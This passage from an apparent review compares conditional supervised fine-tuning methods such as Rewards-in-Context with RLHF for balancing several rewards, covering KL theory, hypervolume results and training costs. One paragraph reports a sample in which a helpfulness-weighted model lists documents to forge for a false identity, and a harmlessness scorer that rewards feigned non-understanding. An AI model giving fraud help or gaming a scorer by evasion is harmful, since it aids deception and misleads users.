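Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on recent ones, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring steps. For single-step responses, they find that the two methods agree exactly only if the reward has one particular distribution, whose cumulative probability rises exponentially up to a maximum. There is no reason to expect real scorers to follow that curve, but approximate agreement is more common. In simulations with randomly generated distributions, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues found a KL divergence of at most 0.01 when there were more than 1,000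 possible outputs, and below 0.5 when there were fewer than ten. In the original four-response example, best-of-10 by weighted reward gives C 40% of the time and A and B 30% each, close to RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$.

These results do not apply well to conditional SFT with several scores. Best-of-N selects for the highest value of one reward, so it is closer to Quark, which conditions on the top quantile, than to a request for scores of (0.4, 0.4). The assumption about rewards also fits dialogue poorly, since the first few words can determine whether the whole response is a refusal.

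The additive assumption also removes the advantage that conditioning had in the second example. If a long answer consists of independent sentences, each of type A, B, C or D, and its score is the average over those sentences, a conditional model asked for (0.4, 0.4) would write answers with roughly the mixture in the last column of that table, with few balanced sentences. Conditioning selects a compromise only when the scorer scores the response as a whole.

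### Requests that no response can satisfy

Suppose the user asks the conditional model for (1, 1), a perfect score on both objectives. None of the four responses has this score, so $P(\mathbf{c} \mid x)$ is zero and the formula for $\pi_{\text{cond}}$ divides zero by zero. This case also violates the assumption in Khalifa and colleagues' theorem that at least one distribution satisfies the constraints.

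Like the formula, the loss doesn't determine how a perfectly trained model would respond to this request. It includes a term only for each combination of prompt and scores in the training data, and no example of this prompt has the label (1, 1). The loss would therefore be the same whether the model responded with C, D or gibberish. C's scores are the closest to the request, but the loss doesn't take closeness between score vectors into account. A real network's response would depend on how it generalises from the other labels and prompts in its finite training data, which can't be predicted by assuming perfect training.

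Rewards-in-Context ordinarily asks for the maximum of both rewards when their weights are equal, because its main rule sets both targets that way. If the rewards conflict so that no response can reach both targets, what a perfectly trained model would produce is undefined.

RLHF has no undefined requests of this kind, because $\pi^*$ exists for every weight vector and every positive $\beta$. But the same weights can lead to very different results. At $\beta = 0.05$, equal weights produced mostly C when C scored (0.7, 0.7), but mostly A and B when C scored (0.4, 0.4).

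### Forward and reverse KL

Real networks approximate these ideals, and the two methods measure the error in opposite directions. Conditional SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)$, the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses from the target distribution. RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. The direction doesn't matter if the network can match its target perfectly, since both divergences can then reach zero.

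Forward and reverse KL lead to different outputs when the model can't match the target distribution. Suppose the target gives "Sorry, no" and "Sure, yes" half the time each, but the model has to choose its two words independently. Minimizing forward KL gives each word its correct overall frequency, so half of the model's outputs are "Sorry, yes" or "Sure, no", which the target never produces. Reverse KL is infinite if the model can produce either of these, so minimizing it makes the model give one of the two valid answers every time and never the other. Each solution has a divergence of ln 2 in the direction it minimizes.

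Language models can make each word depend on the previous ones, so they don't have this exact limitation, but the same tendencies apply to weaker models. An imperfect conditional SFT model should sometimes give responses whose scores differ from those requested. An imperfect RLHF policy may keep only part of its ideal mixture. With C at (0.4, 0.4) and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal mixture of A and B has a penalised reward of 0.45, and a policy that always refuses has 0.38. A training run that ends with the second policy loses only 0.07, but it gives a user with equal weights average rewards of (1, 0).

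The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice from the target. Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining the desired distribution from approximating it, and either step can go wrong. Khalifa and colleagues combine the kind of target RLHF uses with forward KL. Their method samples responses from a proxy model and weights each one by how much more likely it is under the target than under the proxy. Korbak and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of RLHF with a KL penalty, and conclude that staying close to a well-chosen distribution explains RLHF's success better than reward maximisation does. Results from one alternative method are limited support for such a broad claim, but they show that pursuing RLHF's kind of target doesn't require reinforcement learning on a reward.

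A network can also fail by ignoring the scores or weights in its prompt, which leaves the user with no control under either method. Conditional SFT would then reproduce the distribution of its training data, which averages 0.335 on both objectives in the original example. Lee and colleagues show that a weight-conditioned RL policy would instead learn the ideal policy for the average weight vector in training. If training treats both objectives alike, the average weights are equal, and the policy averages 0.575 on both objectives at $\beta = 0.1$.

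## What the direct comparisons measured

The earliest comparisons between conditional SFT and RLHF tested each model at one setting, so they did not measure the range of trade-offs that each method offers. In 2023, the best version of SteerLM received a GPT-4 grade about 104% as high as that of ChatGPT 3.5, an RLHF model, but the two systems had different base models and training data, so the result is weak evidence about the training methods. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* reported that conditioning on a reward score produced results similar to PPO's with about 9% of the computing resources. *HelpSteer2* compared a later version of SteerLM, SteerLM 2.0, with PPO and DPO.

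Comparing two methods at one setting can't show which has the better front, because fronts can cross. Suppose method A reaches rewards of (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) at three settings, and method B reaches (2, 4), (2.9, 2.9) and (4, 2). A scores higher on both rewards at the middle setting. At each of the other two, B scores higher on one reward and ties on the other. Over all three settings, B's hypervolume from (0, 0) is 12.8 and A's is 11. The experiments below therefore vary the setting and compare whole fronts.

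### Rewards-in-Context against RLHF in 2024

Yang and colleagues compared RiC, scalarised RLHF and Rewarded Soups on Llama-2 7B. Rewarded Soups trains one model with RLHF for each reward, then averages the models' parameters. For dialogue, they used HH-RLHF and paired helpfulness with either harmlessness or humour. For summarisation, they used 14,900 Reddit posts and paired faithfulness with each of two summary-quality rewards.

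The RLHF baselines fine-tuned the base model on the responses people had preferred, then ran PPO for one pass over the data. RiC started directly from the base model. Scalarised RLHF had five weightings (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on the first reward), and RiC and Rewarded Soups had eleven. Answers to the 2,000 test prompts were limited to 128 tokens in dialogue and 48 in summarisation.

RiC's Pareto front lay outside those of both baselines on all four pairs of objectives. In dialogue, scalarised RLHF consistently beat Rewarded Soups. RiC's lead was clearest in summarisation, where it was hard to raise the RLHF models' faithfulness. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had lost some of its faithfulness in the first round of SFT.

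In a smaller comparison covering harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, they trained scalarised RLHF only at equal weights because it takes so much compute. Policies trained on a single reward did well on that reward and badly on the others, while RiC had the most even scores of the methods that balanced all three. In a second small comparison, RiC beat MODPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that trains one policy per weight vector. MODPO balanced harmlessness and helpfulness reasonably well but failed to balance summary quality and faithfulness.

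Most of RiC's performance came from its offline stage, which produced a considerable Pareto front on its own. The online rounds then pushed that front outward. Filtering the new responses helped slightly, and mixing in original data made no significant difference. So RiC's success in this experiment depended little on the parts of its method that resemble reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues show the Pareto fronts only as plots and report no hypervolumes or repeated runs, so it is hard to tell a small lead from chance.

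Their sample answers show that the harmlessness score can reward replies that claim not to understand a request. In one example, a user who has worked as a bank teller asks what to do next to get another such job under a false identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, RiC lists the documents to forge. At equal weights, it gives ordinary advice about applying for jobs, including proof of identity and a résumé. With all the weight on harmlessness, it responds with a question about what a "fake identity" is and a statement that it isn't sure it understands. Yang and colleagues note that such replies are common at this setting. A clear refusal with a reason would be more useful to most people, but a front of average rewards doesn't show the difference if the scorer rates both kinds of reply alike.

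### Hypervolumes on the same dialogue task

In a similar quantitative comparison, He and colleagues tested Multi-Objective Control, their weight-conditioned RL policy, against RiC, scalarised RLHF and Rewarded Soups on prompts from HH-RLHF. They used only the five weightings that Yang and colleagues had used for scalarised RLHF, and eleven for the other methods.

| Measure | Reward pair | Multi-Objective Control | RiC | Scalarised RLHF | Rewarded Soups |
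|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | harmless, helpful | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |
| Hypervolume | humour, helpful | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Order correlation | harmless, helpful | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Order correlation | humour, helpful | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance | harmless, helpful | 1.600 | 1.363 | 1.110 | 1.015 |
| Mean distance | humour, helpful | 1.439 | 1.260 | 1.057 | 1.005 |

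RiC and scalarised RLHF have nearly the same hypervolume. RiC's is 2% higher on harmlessness against helpfulness and 1% lower on humour against helpfulness. The missing weightings can only have lowered scalarised RLHF's hypervolume, so with eleven weightings it might have overtaken RiC on the first pair and extended its lead on the second. RiC doesn't show the clear advantage over scalarised RLHF here that Yang and colleagues saw, but it does beat Rewarded Soups on this data, as they also found.

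The order correlation (Kendall's tau) measures whether a model's results follow changes in the weights. He and colleagues sorted each method's points by their angle in reward space and compared this order with the order of the weights. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RiC's eleven settings make 55 pairs, so its score of 0.78 means that six pairs were in the wrong order. A user who moved the weight towards humour would sometimes have got an answer that leaned further towards helpfulness. Scalarised RLHF had every pair in the right order, but its five settings make only ten pairs.

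RiC's points were also further apart on average than those of either baseline. The number of settings doesn't explain this, because the measure favours scalarised RLHF. If points lay along a straight line in proportion to their weights, the mean distance between points would be 20% larger for the five RLHF weightings than for the eleven evenly spaced ones. On this task, RiC covered a wider range of trade-offs than RLHF but was less reliable in moving between them.

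Multi-Objective Control beat RiC on every measure. The hypervolume gap was 10% for harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness Multi-Objective Control scored more than twice as high. He and colleagues also tried four random sets of weightings that their policy had not trained on, and its points dominated RiC's in most cases. This is a harder test for Multi-Objective Control than for RiC, which never trains on weightings.

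Gu and colleagues also compared ParetoHqD with RiC. Both methods use a supervised loss, so the comparison is about how to choose and label data, not whether imitation or reinforcement learning gives better trade-offs.

### The contrary result in 2026

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B and used the same dialogue scorers as Yang and colleagues, but they reached a different ranking. Their main dialogue dataset was BeaverTails. They report the following hypervolumes as means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

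| Method | BeaverTails: harmless, helpful | BeaverTails: humour, helpful | Summarisation: quality, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 1.478 ± 0.111 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.470 ± 0.026 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 5.540 ± 0.137 | 0.923 ± 0.024 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 4.464 ± 0.093 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| RiC | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 4.547 ± 0.493 | 1.321 ± 0.035 |

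On harmlessness against helpfulness, RiC has the lowest hypervolume of the five methods. MAESTRO's hypervolume is 60% higher, and that of Rewarded Soups, which RiC had beaten in 2024, is 33% higher. Both gaps are many times larger than the variation between seeds. On humour against helpfulness, RiC again has a lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups, but RiC's results vary so much that the gap is only about two standard deviations.

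In the summarisation column, by contrast, RiC's hypervolume is 43% higher than that of Rewarded Soups, in line with the 2024 result. MAESTRO's mean is 12% above RiC's, a gap of about 1.5 times MAESTRO's standard deviation. Since the two summarisation rewards hardly conflict, this column mostly shows which method raised both scores.

Panacea's results make it hard to credit reinforcement learning in general for the dialogue scores. Panacea is a weight-conditioned RL policy like MAESTRO, yet it scored only slightly higher than RiC on harmlessness against helpfulness, about the same on humour against helpfulness, and far lower on summarisation. In both dialogue columns, Panacea was further from MAESTRO than from RiC. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, so a weak implementation could be part of the reason. Still, the choice of RL method mattered at least as much here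 as the choice between RL and imitation.

#### Does each user get the right point?

Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which point, so Lee and colleagues also computed the weighted reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}$ at each of the eleven settings, using the weights the model had received. The table gives the average and lowest values across the settings.

| Method | Harmless, helpful: average | Harmless, helpful: worst | Humour, helpful: average | Humour, helpful: worst | Summarisation: average | Summarisation: worst |
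|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.505 | 1.084 | 0.604 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 | 0.407 | 1.232 | 0.665 | 0.645 | −0.184 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.976 | 0.293 | 0.995 | 0.349 | 0.329 | −0.274 |
| Panacea | 0.766 | 0.315 | 0.766 | 0.196 | 0.670 | −0.618 |
| RiC | 0.828 | 0.024 | 0.901 | −0.049 | 0.331 | −0.244 |

In dialogue, RiC is weak mainly at particular settings. Its average is higher than Panacea's on both pairs, but its worst-setting score is the lowest of all five methods. On harmlessness against helpfulness, its best and worst settings differ by 2.162 points, compared with 1.161 for MAESTRO. Depending on the setting, users of the RiC model would therefore do about as well as users of the other models or much worse.

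These measures suit RL methods because PPO trains on the same weighted sum. RiC depends on its rule for turning weights into target scores, and a poor rule would lower its results even if the model matched every reachable target. This matters less for choosing a system, since a user needs both the rule and the model to work, than for explaining the result. The table can't show whether poor results come from the model or from the rule that sets its targets.

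The summarisation results again partly reverse the pattern. RiC's worst setting is slightly better than MAESTRO's, and its spread between best and worst settings is the smallest of the five (1.324), though Lee and colleagues point out that a small spread can also mean that a model ignores the weights. Panacea has the highest average but the lowest hypervolume, so the best method depends on the measure. Because the rewards conflict so little, a method can increase its average by raising both scores and its hypervolume by spreading its points further apart.

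#### The missing comparison with scalarised RLHF

Neither table includes scalarised RLHF. Lee and colleagues plot its front and report that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it and dominates RiC. This doesn't imply that scalarised RLHF beats RiC, because both could lie below MAESTRO. The figures directly reverse only the 2024 ranking of RiC and Rewarded Soups.

The plots also cover HH-RLHF, the dataset Yang and colleagues used. MAESTRO has the outermost front there for both pairs of dialogue objectives, ahead of RiC. Lee and colleagues say its margin is widest on BeaverTails, but they don't give hypervolumes for HH-RLHF. With three dialogue objectives on BeaverTails, MAESTRO covered a wider region than RiC and the two methods that average experts.

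### Training cost

Both groups measured the compute needed to train models to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. Yang and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset and V100 GPUs, while Lee and colleagues used the BeaverTails dataset and newer A100 GPUs.

| GPU hours | HH-RLHF, 2024 | BeaverTails, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised RLHF, all weightings | 1,477.1 (five) | 101.94 (eleven) |
| Scalarised RLHF, average per weighting | 295.4 | 9.27 |
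| Rewarded Soups, two experts | 622.7 | 18.53 |
| RiC | 153.2 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | not tested | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | not tested | 8.95 |

The 2024 figure for RiC includes 54.0 hours for the offline stage and 49.6 for each of two online rounds. RiC took about 10% as long as the full sweep of scalarised RLHF in the 2024 experiment and about 20% as long in the 2026 one. All of RiC's training took about half as long as a single PPO run in 2024, but more than twice as long in 2026, slightly longer than the two runs that Rewarded Soups needs.

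Dataset size accounts for most of this change. PPO made one pass over the prompts in both experiments, so its compute time grows with the number of prompts, which was about 160,000 in HH-RLHF and 30,000 in BeaverTails. RiC's recipe instead fixes the number of steps, and Lee and colleagues kept the original step counts. With 161,000 prompts, their PPO run would take about 50 hours instead of 9.27, or 2.5 times as long as RiC. The ratio in 2024 was 1.9, so the two sets of measurements are fairly consistent once the difference in data is taken into account.

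Conditional SFT clearly takes less compute than training one RLHF policy for every weighting. Whether it takes less than training one weight-conditioned policy depends on how long each method trains. MAESTRO took about as long as a single PPO run and less than half as long as RiC. By the same calculation, one pass of MAESTRO over a dataset the size of HH-RLHF would take about 48 hours, more than twice as long as RiC.

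### Why the rankings differ

The 2024 and 2026 experiments share a base model, dialogue scorers and most of the listed training settings, but they differ in several other ways.

| | RiC experiment, 2024 | MAESTRO experiment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2 7B with low-rank adapters | The same |
| Dialogue data | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails and HH-RLHF |
| Summarisation data | Reddit posts | Reddit posts |
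| Dialogue reward models | Two GPT-2 scorers and a humour classifier | The same three |
| Weightings for scalarised RLHF | 5 | 11 |
| Settings for RiC and Rewarded Soups | 11 | 11 |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Five seeds for the hypervolumes |
| Tuning of rival methods | One listed configuration for RLHF | Original settings for RiC, learning-rate sweep for Panacea |
| Who ran the rival method | The designers of RiC ran RLHF | The designers of MAESTRO ran RiC |
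| Scorers for the fronts | Reward models used in training | The same, with a further check on other reward models |
| Human judgement | None reported | None reported |

The dialogue dataset is the most promising explanation for the reversal between RiC and Rewarded Soups. RiC outperformed Rewarded Soups on HH-RLHF in the experiments of Yang and colleagues and of He and colleagues, but did worse on BeaverTails. On summarisation, where both groups used the same kind of data and the same pair of scorers, the ranking was the same both times. However, no one has yet run the two methods on both dialogue datasets and published hypervolumes for each.

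The change of dataset could hurt RiC in more than one way, including through BeaverTails' longer prompts. Lee and colleagues suggest that an instruction about weights has less influence over the answer when the prompt contains more text. Rewarded Soups would not have this problem because it puts no such instruction in the prompt. But RiC writes its scores between the user's text and the answer, where a long prompt should interfere less.

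Repetition of the training data may matter more. Lee and colleagues list 20,000 offline steps for RiC but not the batch size for this stage. At the original batch size of eight, those steps cover 160,000 examples, which is one pass over HH-RLHF but more than five over the 30,000 examples in BeaverTails. Repeating the data so often could lead the model to memorise particular responses instead of learning how scores relate to text. Training RiC on BeaverTails for one, two and five passes would test this with little compute.

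The reported tuning was also uneven. Lee and colleagues searched over learning rates for Panacea and checked that MAESTRO beats Bone Soups at three learning rates. They report no such search for RiC, whose settings came from an experiment on another dataset. The 2024 experiment has the opposite imbalance, since Yang and colleagues list a single configuration for PPO, a method they call unstable. Both papers list nearly the same PPO settings, including the KL coefficient, learning rate and clipping range. One difference is the batch size, which was 8 in the 2024 paper's general settings and 64 for PPO in the 2026 paper. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which responses to reinforce, so the RLHF experts may have trained better in the later experiment.

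Neither the number of weightings nor the invention of MAESTRO can explain the reversal, in which Rewarded Soups moved ahead of RiC. The number of weightings changed only for scalarised RLHF, while Rewarded Soups had eleven in both experiments. MAESTRO accounts for a new leader, but not for the rise of Rewarded Soups, which was already an old method in 2026.

Chance could explain the smaller gaps. Across five seeds, the standard deviation of RiC's hypervolume was 3% of the mean on one BeaverTails pair and 11% on the other. Differences of 1% or 2%, like those between RiC and scalarised RLHF in the results of He and colleagues, are too small to interpret without repeated runs. The 33% gap on harmlessness against helpfulness is large enough to interpret without them.

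Each paper also reports its own method as the best overall. This needn't be unfair, because researchers know their own method well and naturally spend more time getting it to work, but it makes the ranking of the baselines more informative than the ranking of the winner. Neither Lee and colleagues nor He and colleagues had an obvious stake in whether Rewarded Soups beat RiC, yet they rank the two differently in dialogue. This again suggests a real difference between the datasets, not just partiality towards one's own method.

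In both the 2024 and the 2026 experiments, RiC produced better summarisation fronts than Rewarded Soups and used far less compute than a full sweep of scalarised RLHF. The broader 2024 claim, that conditional SFT gives better trade-offs than RLHF, failed in dialogue, where MAESTRO beat RiC on both datasets and Multi-Objective Control beat it on HH-RLHF. It remains unclear whether RiC beats scalarised RLHF, because the only hypervolumes that compare the two are nearly equal and were computed with fewer points for one method.

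### A newer base model

Llama-2 7B dates from 2023, and a stronger base model could change the comparison. Yang and colleagues tested RiC on models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models generally had better Pareto fronts, but a test of RiC alone can't show whether RLHF would benefit more or less than RiC from the extra size.

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, trained RiC, scalarised RLHF and multi-objective decoding on Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size. They used HH-RLHF to test the trade-off between humour and helpfulness, varying the weights in steps of 0.2, which gives six settings. All three methods were baselines for MATO, which does no training. MATO adjusts the model's token probabilities as it writes by comparing its predictions with and without a description of each objective in the prompt.

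The three trained methods all produced smooth fronts with well-spaced points, which is some evidence that conditional SFT can still give users usable control on a newer model. However, the implementation of RiC may differ from the original, because Luo and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning with the preferences and their weights in the prompt, not target scores. If it does, they tested supervised training with a different input and without the rule for converting weights into scores.

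Describing the preferences in the prompt gave higher rewards overall than any of the trained methods, but the points were unevenly spread, so changing the weights gave poor control. Luo and colleagues suggest that the trained models suffered from differences between their training and test data. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts alone barely steered Llama-2 7B before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B already follows instructions well, and further training on HH-RLHF responses may reduce its quality somewhat. For newer models, a comparison between conditional SFT and RLHF therefore also needs to include a prompted model with no further training.

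The difference in training time was larger than in either earlier experiment. RiC took 3.4 hours, about 2% of the 143.77 hours scalarised RLHF took. Once trained, both took 0.05 seconds per token, while multi-objective decoding took 0.12 because it runs several models at once. Luo and colleagues plot the fronts but don't report hypervolumes or rank the three trained methods. Their experiment therefore confirms on a newer model that conditional SFT takes less time to train than a sweep of RLHF policies, but it doesn't show which of the two has the better front.

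## Data coverage, sampling and obedience to the requested scores

RiC's low hypervolumes in dialogue have a possible explanation in the data that conditional SFT learns from. The argument has four premises:

1. Conditional SFT learns only from the scored responses in its training set.
2. Few of those responses score high on several objectives at once.
3. A model trained by imitation does poorly on requests for which it has seen few examples.
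4. RLHF samples new responses and reinforces the good ones, so it can reach combinations of scores that the dataset lacks.

If the premises hold, conditional SFT's front should lag behind RLHF's wherever the data are thin.

### How rare are responses near the front?

Yang and colleagues observed that few of the responses in HH-RLHF lie near the front. For a rough estimate of how few, suppose both scores are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.65, close to what Lee and colleagues measured on an SFT model's responses. About one response in a thousand would then be more than one standard deviation above average on both scores, or 160 in a dataset of 160,000. If the scores were uncorrelated, there would be about 4,000.

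This scarcity favours RLHF only if there are good responses that are missing from the dataset but likely enough for a policy to sample. When a user asks for help with fraud, perhaps no response scores high on both rewards, and then RLHF can't find one either.

The published hypervolumes only partly support the idea that conflict between rewards makes the data thin. If it did, RiC should lag most where the conflict is strongest. MAESTRO's lead over RiC was smallest on summarisation, where the rewards hardly conflict. But on BeaverTails its lead was larger for humour and helpfulness than for harmlessness and helpfulness, which conflict more. Multi-Objective Control's lead on HH-RLHF was also larger for humour and helpfulness. These leads are only a rough guide because they depend on the reference points. Thin data could still explain RiC's lag if humorous replies are rare in both datasets,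 but the data would then be short of humorous replies rather than responses that balance two objectives.

### What the model's own samples add

Conditional SFT does not always learn only from its original dataset. RiC does so in its offline stage, but in its online stage the model trains on its own responses. Yang and colleagues compared zero, one and two online rounds on two pairs of objectives, harmlessness against helpfulness and one summarisation pair. The extra rounds improved the Pareto front on both, as one would expect if the original data lacked examples near it.

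The comparison doesn't isolate coverage, however, because each online round also adds 4,000 training steps at a lower learning rate. Part of the gain could come from longer training. Training for the same extra steps on the original responses would separate the two effects. The offline model didn't have a poor front, which suggests that a shortage of examples wasn't severely limiting it.

A sharper test is to compare tasks whose labelled data differ in how well they match what the base model already knows. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) compared RiC with three RL methods on molecules, DNA sequences and summaries of Reddit posts. One of the three was the paper's own method, IterativeRS, which trains an expert for each reward, as Rewarded Soups does, but merges the experts repeatedly during training. Each task had three rewards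 with equal weights.

| Average score | Scalarised RLHF (variant) | Rewarded Soups | IterativeRS | RiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 | 0.677 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 | 0.584 |
| Summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 | 0.452 |

For molecules and DNA, the scores are averages over the undominated samples among each method's 10,000. For summaries, they are averages over all responses, and one score measures word overlap with a reference summary.

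On molecules, the RL methods scored about twice as high as RiC. The base model had learned from two million molecules in one collection, while the labelled examples came from another. Ghari and colleagues suggest that RL, unlike RiC, could explore beyond the labelled examples. The scores support this explanation. The researchers used the training data to scale each reward to between 0 and 1, so the RL averages, which are above 1, fall outside the range of those data, while RiC's average falls within it.

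However, the RL models may have scored well partly by producing larger molecules like those in the pretraining data. Two of the rewards were high polarisability and low internal energy, which both tend to come with larger molecules, and the labelled dataset contains only small ones. The network that scored the results was also trained on these small molecules, so its predictions for larger ones may be unreliable.

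On DNA, where the pretraining and labelled data matched closely, RiC beat both scalarised RLHF and Rewarded Soups, though its scores were less even across the three rewards. On summaries, RiC and scalarised RLHF nearly tied. The results on the three tasks fit the coverage argument well, but the tasks differ in much more than coverage. The experiment also tested only equal weights, so it doesn't compare how the methods trade one reward for another.

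### Is generating, filtering and retraining already reinforcement learning?

Sampling responses, discarding the bad ones and imitating the rest is closely related to RL. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if a filter keeps a response and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient of the probability that the filter keeps a sample is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[a(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[a(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

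The right-hand side is also the direction in which SFT on the kept responses moves the model, up to a constant factor. The first training step is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 or 0. Later steps differ because the model changes while the pool of responses stays the same.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats success conditioning as a general way to improve policies by collecting attempts and imitating the successful ones. Its examples include Decision Transformer and STaR, which fine-tunes a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove that when a conditional model has only the labels "success" and "failure", and collects all its data by requesting success, each round has the same objective as reward-weighted regression.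 This older RL method imitates each action in proportion to its reward.

RiC's online stage differs from both because it relabels responses with the scores they actually receive. When a response falls short of a request for (4, 4), the model gets no training example for (4, 4) from it. The model's answers to that request can improve only if what it learns from nearby scores generalizes to (4, 4). An RL policy conditioned on preference weights would update its behaviour for the same weights it was given when it generated the response.

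The methods differ even more in how many times they collect new responses. RiC does so at most twice, while one PPO pass over the 30,000 prompts of BeaverTails, with 64 prompts per batch, does so about 470 times. Repetition matters because each update can make good responses more common in the next batch. If a kind of response starts at 0.1% of all responses and every round doubles its odds, it reaches 0.4% after two rounds and about 50% after ten.

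Training on its own samples also exposes a model to its own mistakes. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, argues that RLHF beats SFT for this reason. An SFT model learns to continue text from the dataset, but when it writes, it continues its own text. One error can then lead to unfamiliar text and further errors. The known bound on the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\epsilon$ for imitation from a fixed dataset, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on familiar text. It grows only as $T\epsilon$ if an expert also supplies the right action for situations the learner creates. For 128 tokens and an error rate of 0.001, the two terms are about 16 and 0.13.

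RLHF doesn't fully meet the conditions for the smaller bound, because a reward model scores a finished response and doesn't supply the right next token. The argument also supports RiC's online stage to some extent, since that stage trains on the model's own text. It supports using fresh samples more than it supports maximising reward.

### When does conditioning on a high return work?

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) provides a good theoretical treatment of the coverage premise. It studies agents trained with supervised learning to choose actions given the current state and the episode's total reward, or return. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the return is the score of the finished response.

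Let $f$ be the requested return and $J(\pi_f)$ the average return that the policy obtains. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the shortfall satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Near-determinism.** The same action in the same state has the same result, except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
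- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the process that produced the data earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$, which must be above zero.
- **Consistent targets.** After each step, the target falls by the reward just received, so it always equals the return still to be earned.

Text generation meets the first condition with $\epsilon = 0$ when a fixed reward model supplies the score. Sun points out that the result of choosing a token is known in advance, because the system appends it to the text. The targets are also consistent, since the only reward comes at the end and the score in the prompt stays the same until then. The bound is therefore zero whenever coverage holds. A perfectly trained model would obtain at least the requested score on average, and it would be optimal if the user requested the highest attainable score for each prompt.

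The theorem's coverage condition applies to a single return. Its natural extension to several scores requires every prompt to have some chance of a response with the whole requested combination. At equal weights, RiC usually requests the maximum on both rewards. This request fails the coverage condition when the rewards conflict, so the guarantee doesn't apply where users want a balance.

The assumption of determinism can also fail when people give the scores or when the conversation continues with a user who may react in different ways. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.9, while the second gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every episode in the data with a return of 1 used the second action, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Similarly, requesting a perfect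 human rating could favour an answer that a few raters love and most dislike.

#### Rare returns with finite data

With finite data, coverage becomes a matter of degree. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a bound for this case that grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and its sampling-error term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples. If the requested return becomes ten times rarer, keeping that term the same size takes 10,000 times as much data. This is the worst case, and a network that generalises well between neighbouring scores may need far less.

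Good returns can be extremely rare even when each good action is fairly common. In one of their examples, an agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, a good action earns one point, but the agent in the data takes it only a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, a good action earns half a point, and the agent takes it half the time. Earning three points takes three good actions in a row on the better branch, which has a probability of 0.001, and six on the worse branch, which has a probability of about 0.016. Conditioning on three points therefore selects the worse branch about 94% of the time. Conditioning would select the better branch only if the requested return were too high to reach on the worse one, and the number of samples needed to see such a return grows exponentially with episode length.

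Experiments with a simulated point moving in a plane produced the same kind of failure. The data came from a random walk, and the reward was 1 in the goal region. When the reward was −1 in a surrounding ring, few recorded walks had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though an RL method that estimated the value of individual steps still did better. By analogy, a scorer that gives partial credit should suit conditional SFT better than one that rewards only complete success.

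Value-based methods also benefit from *stitching*, which combines the first part of one recorded path with the second part of another that crosses it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioned models can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. This limitation matters less for text, because two responses to a prompt share a state only until their first different word and never cross again. With either training method, combining the opening of one answer with the detail of another requires a network that treats similar texts alike.

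### Can imitating past successes make a policy worse?

Eysenbach and colleagues identify a different problem, which more data doesn't solve. When a conditional model collects its own data for several requests, it learns from the pooled results. They show that this is equivalent to averaging the model's behaviour across all the requests and then, for each request, reweighting that average towards actions that achieved the requested outcome. The reweighting always improves on the average, but the average may be worse for a given request than the model's existing behaviour.

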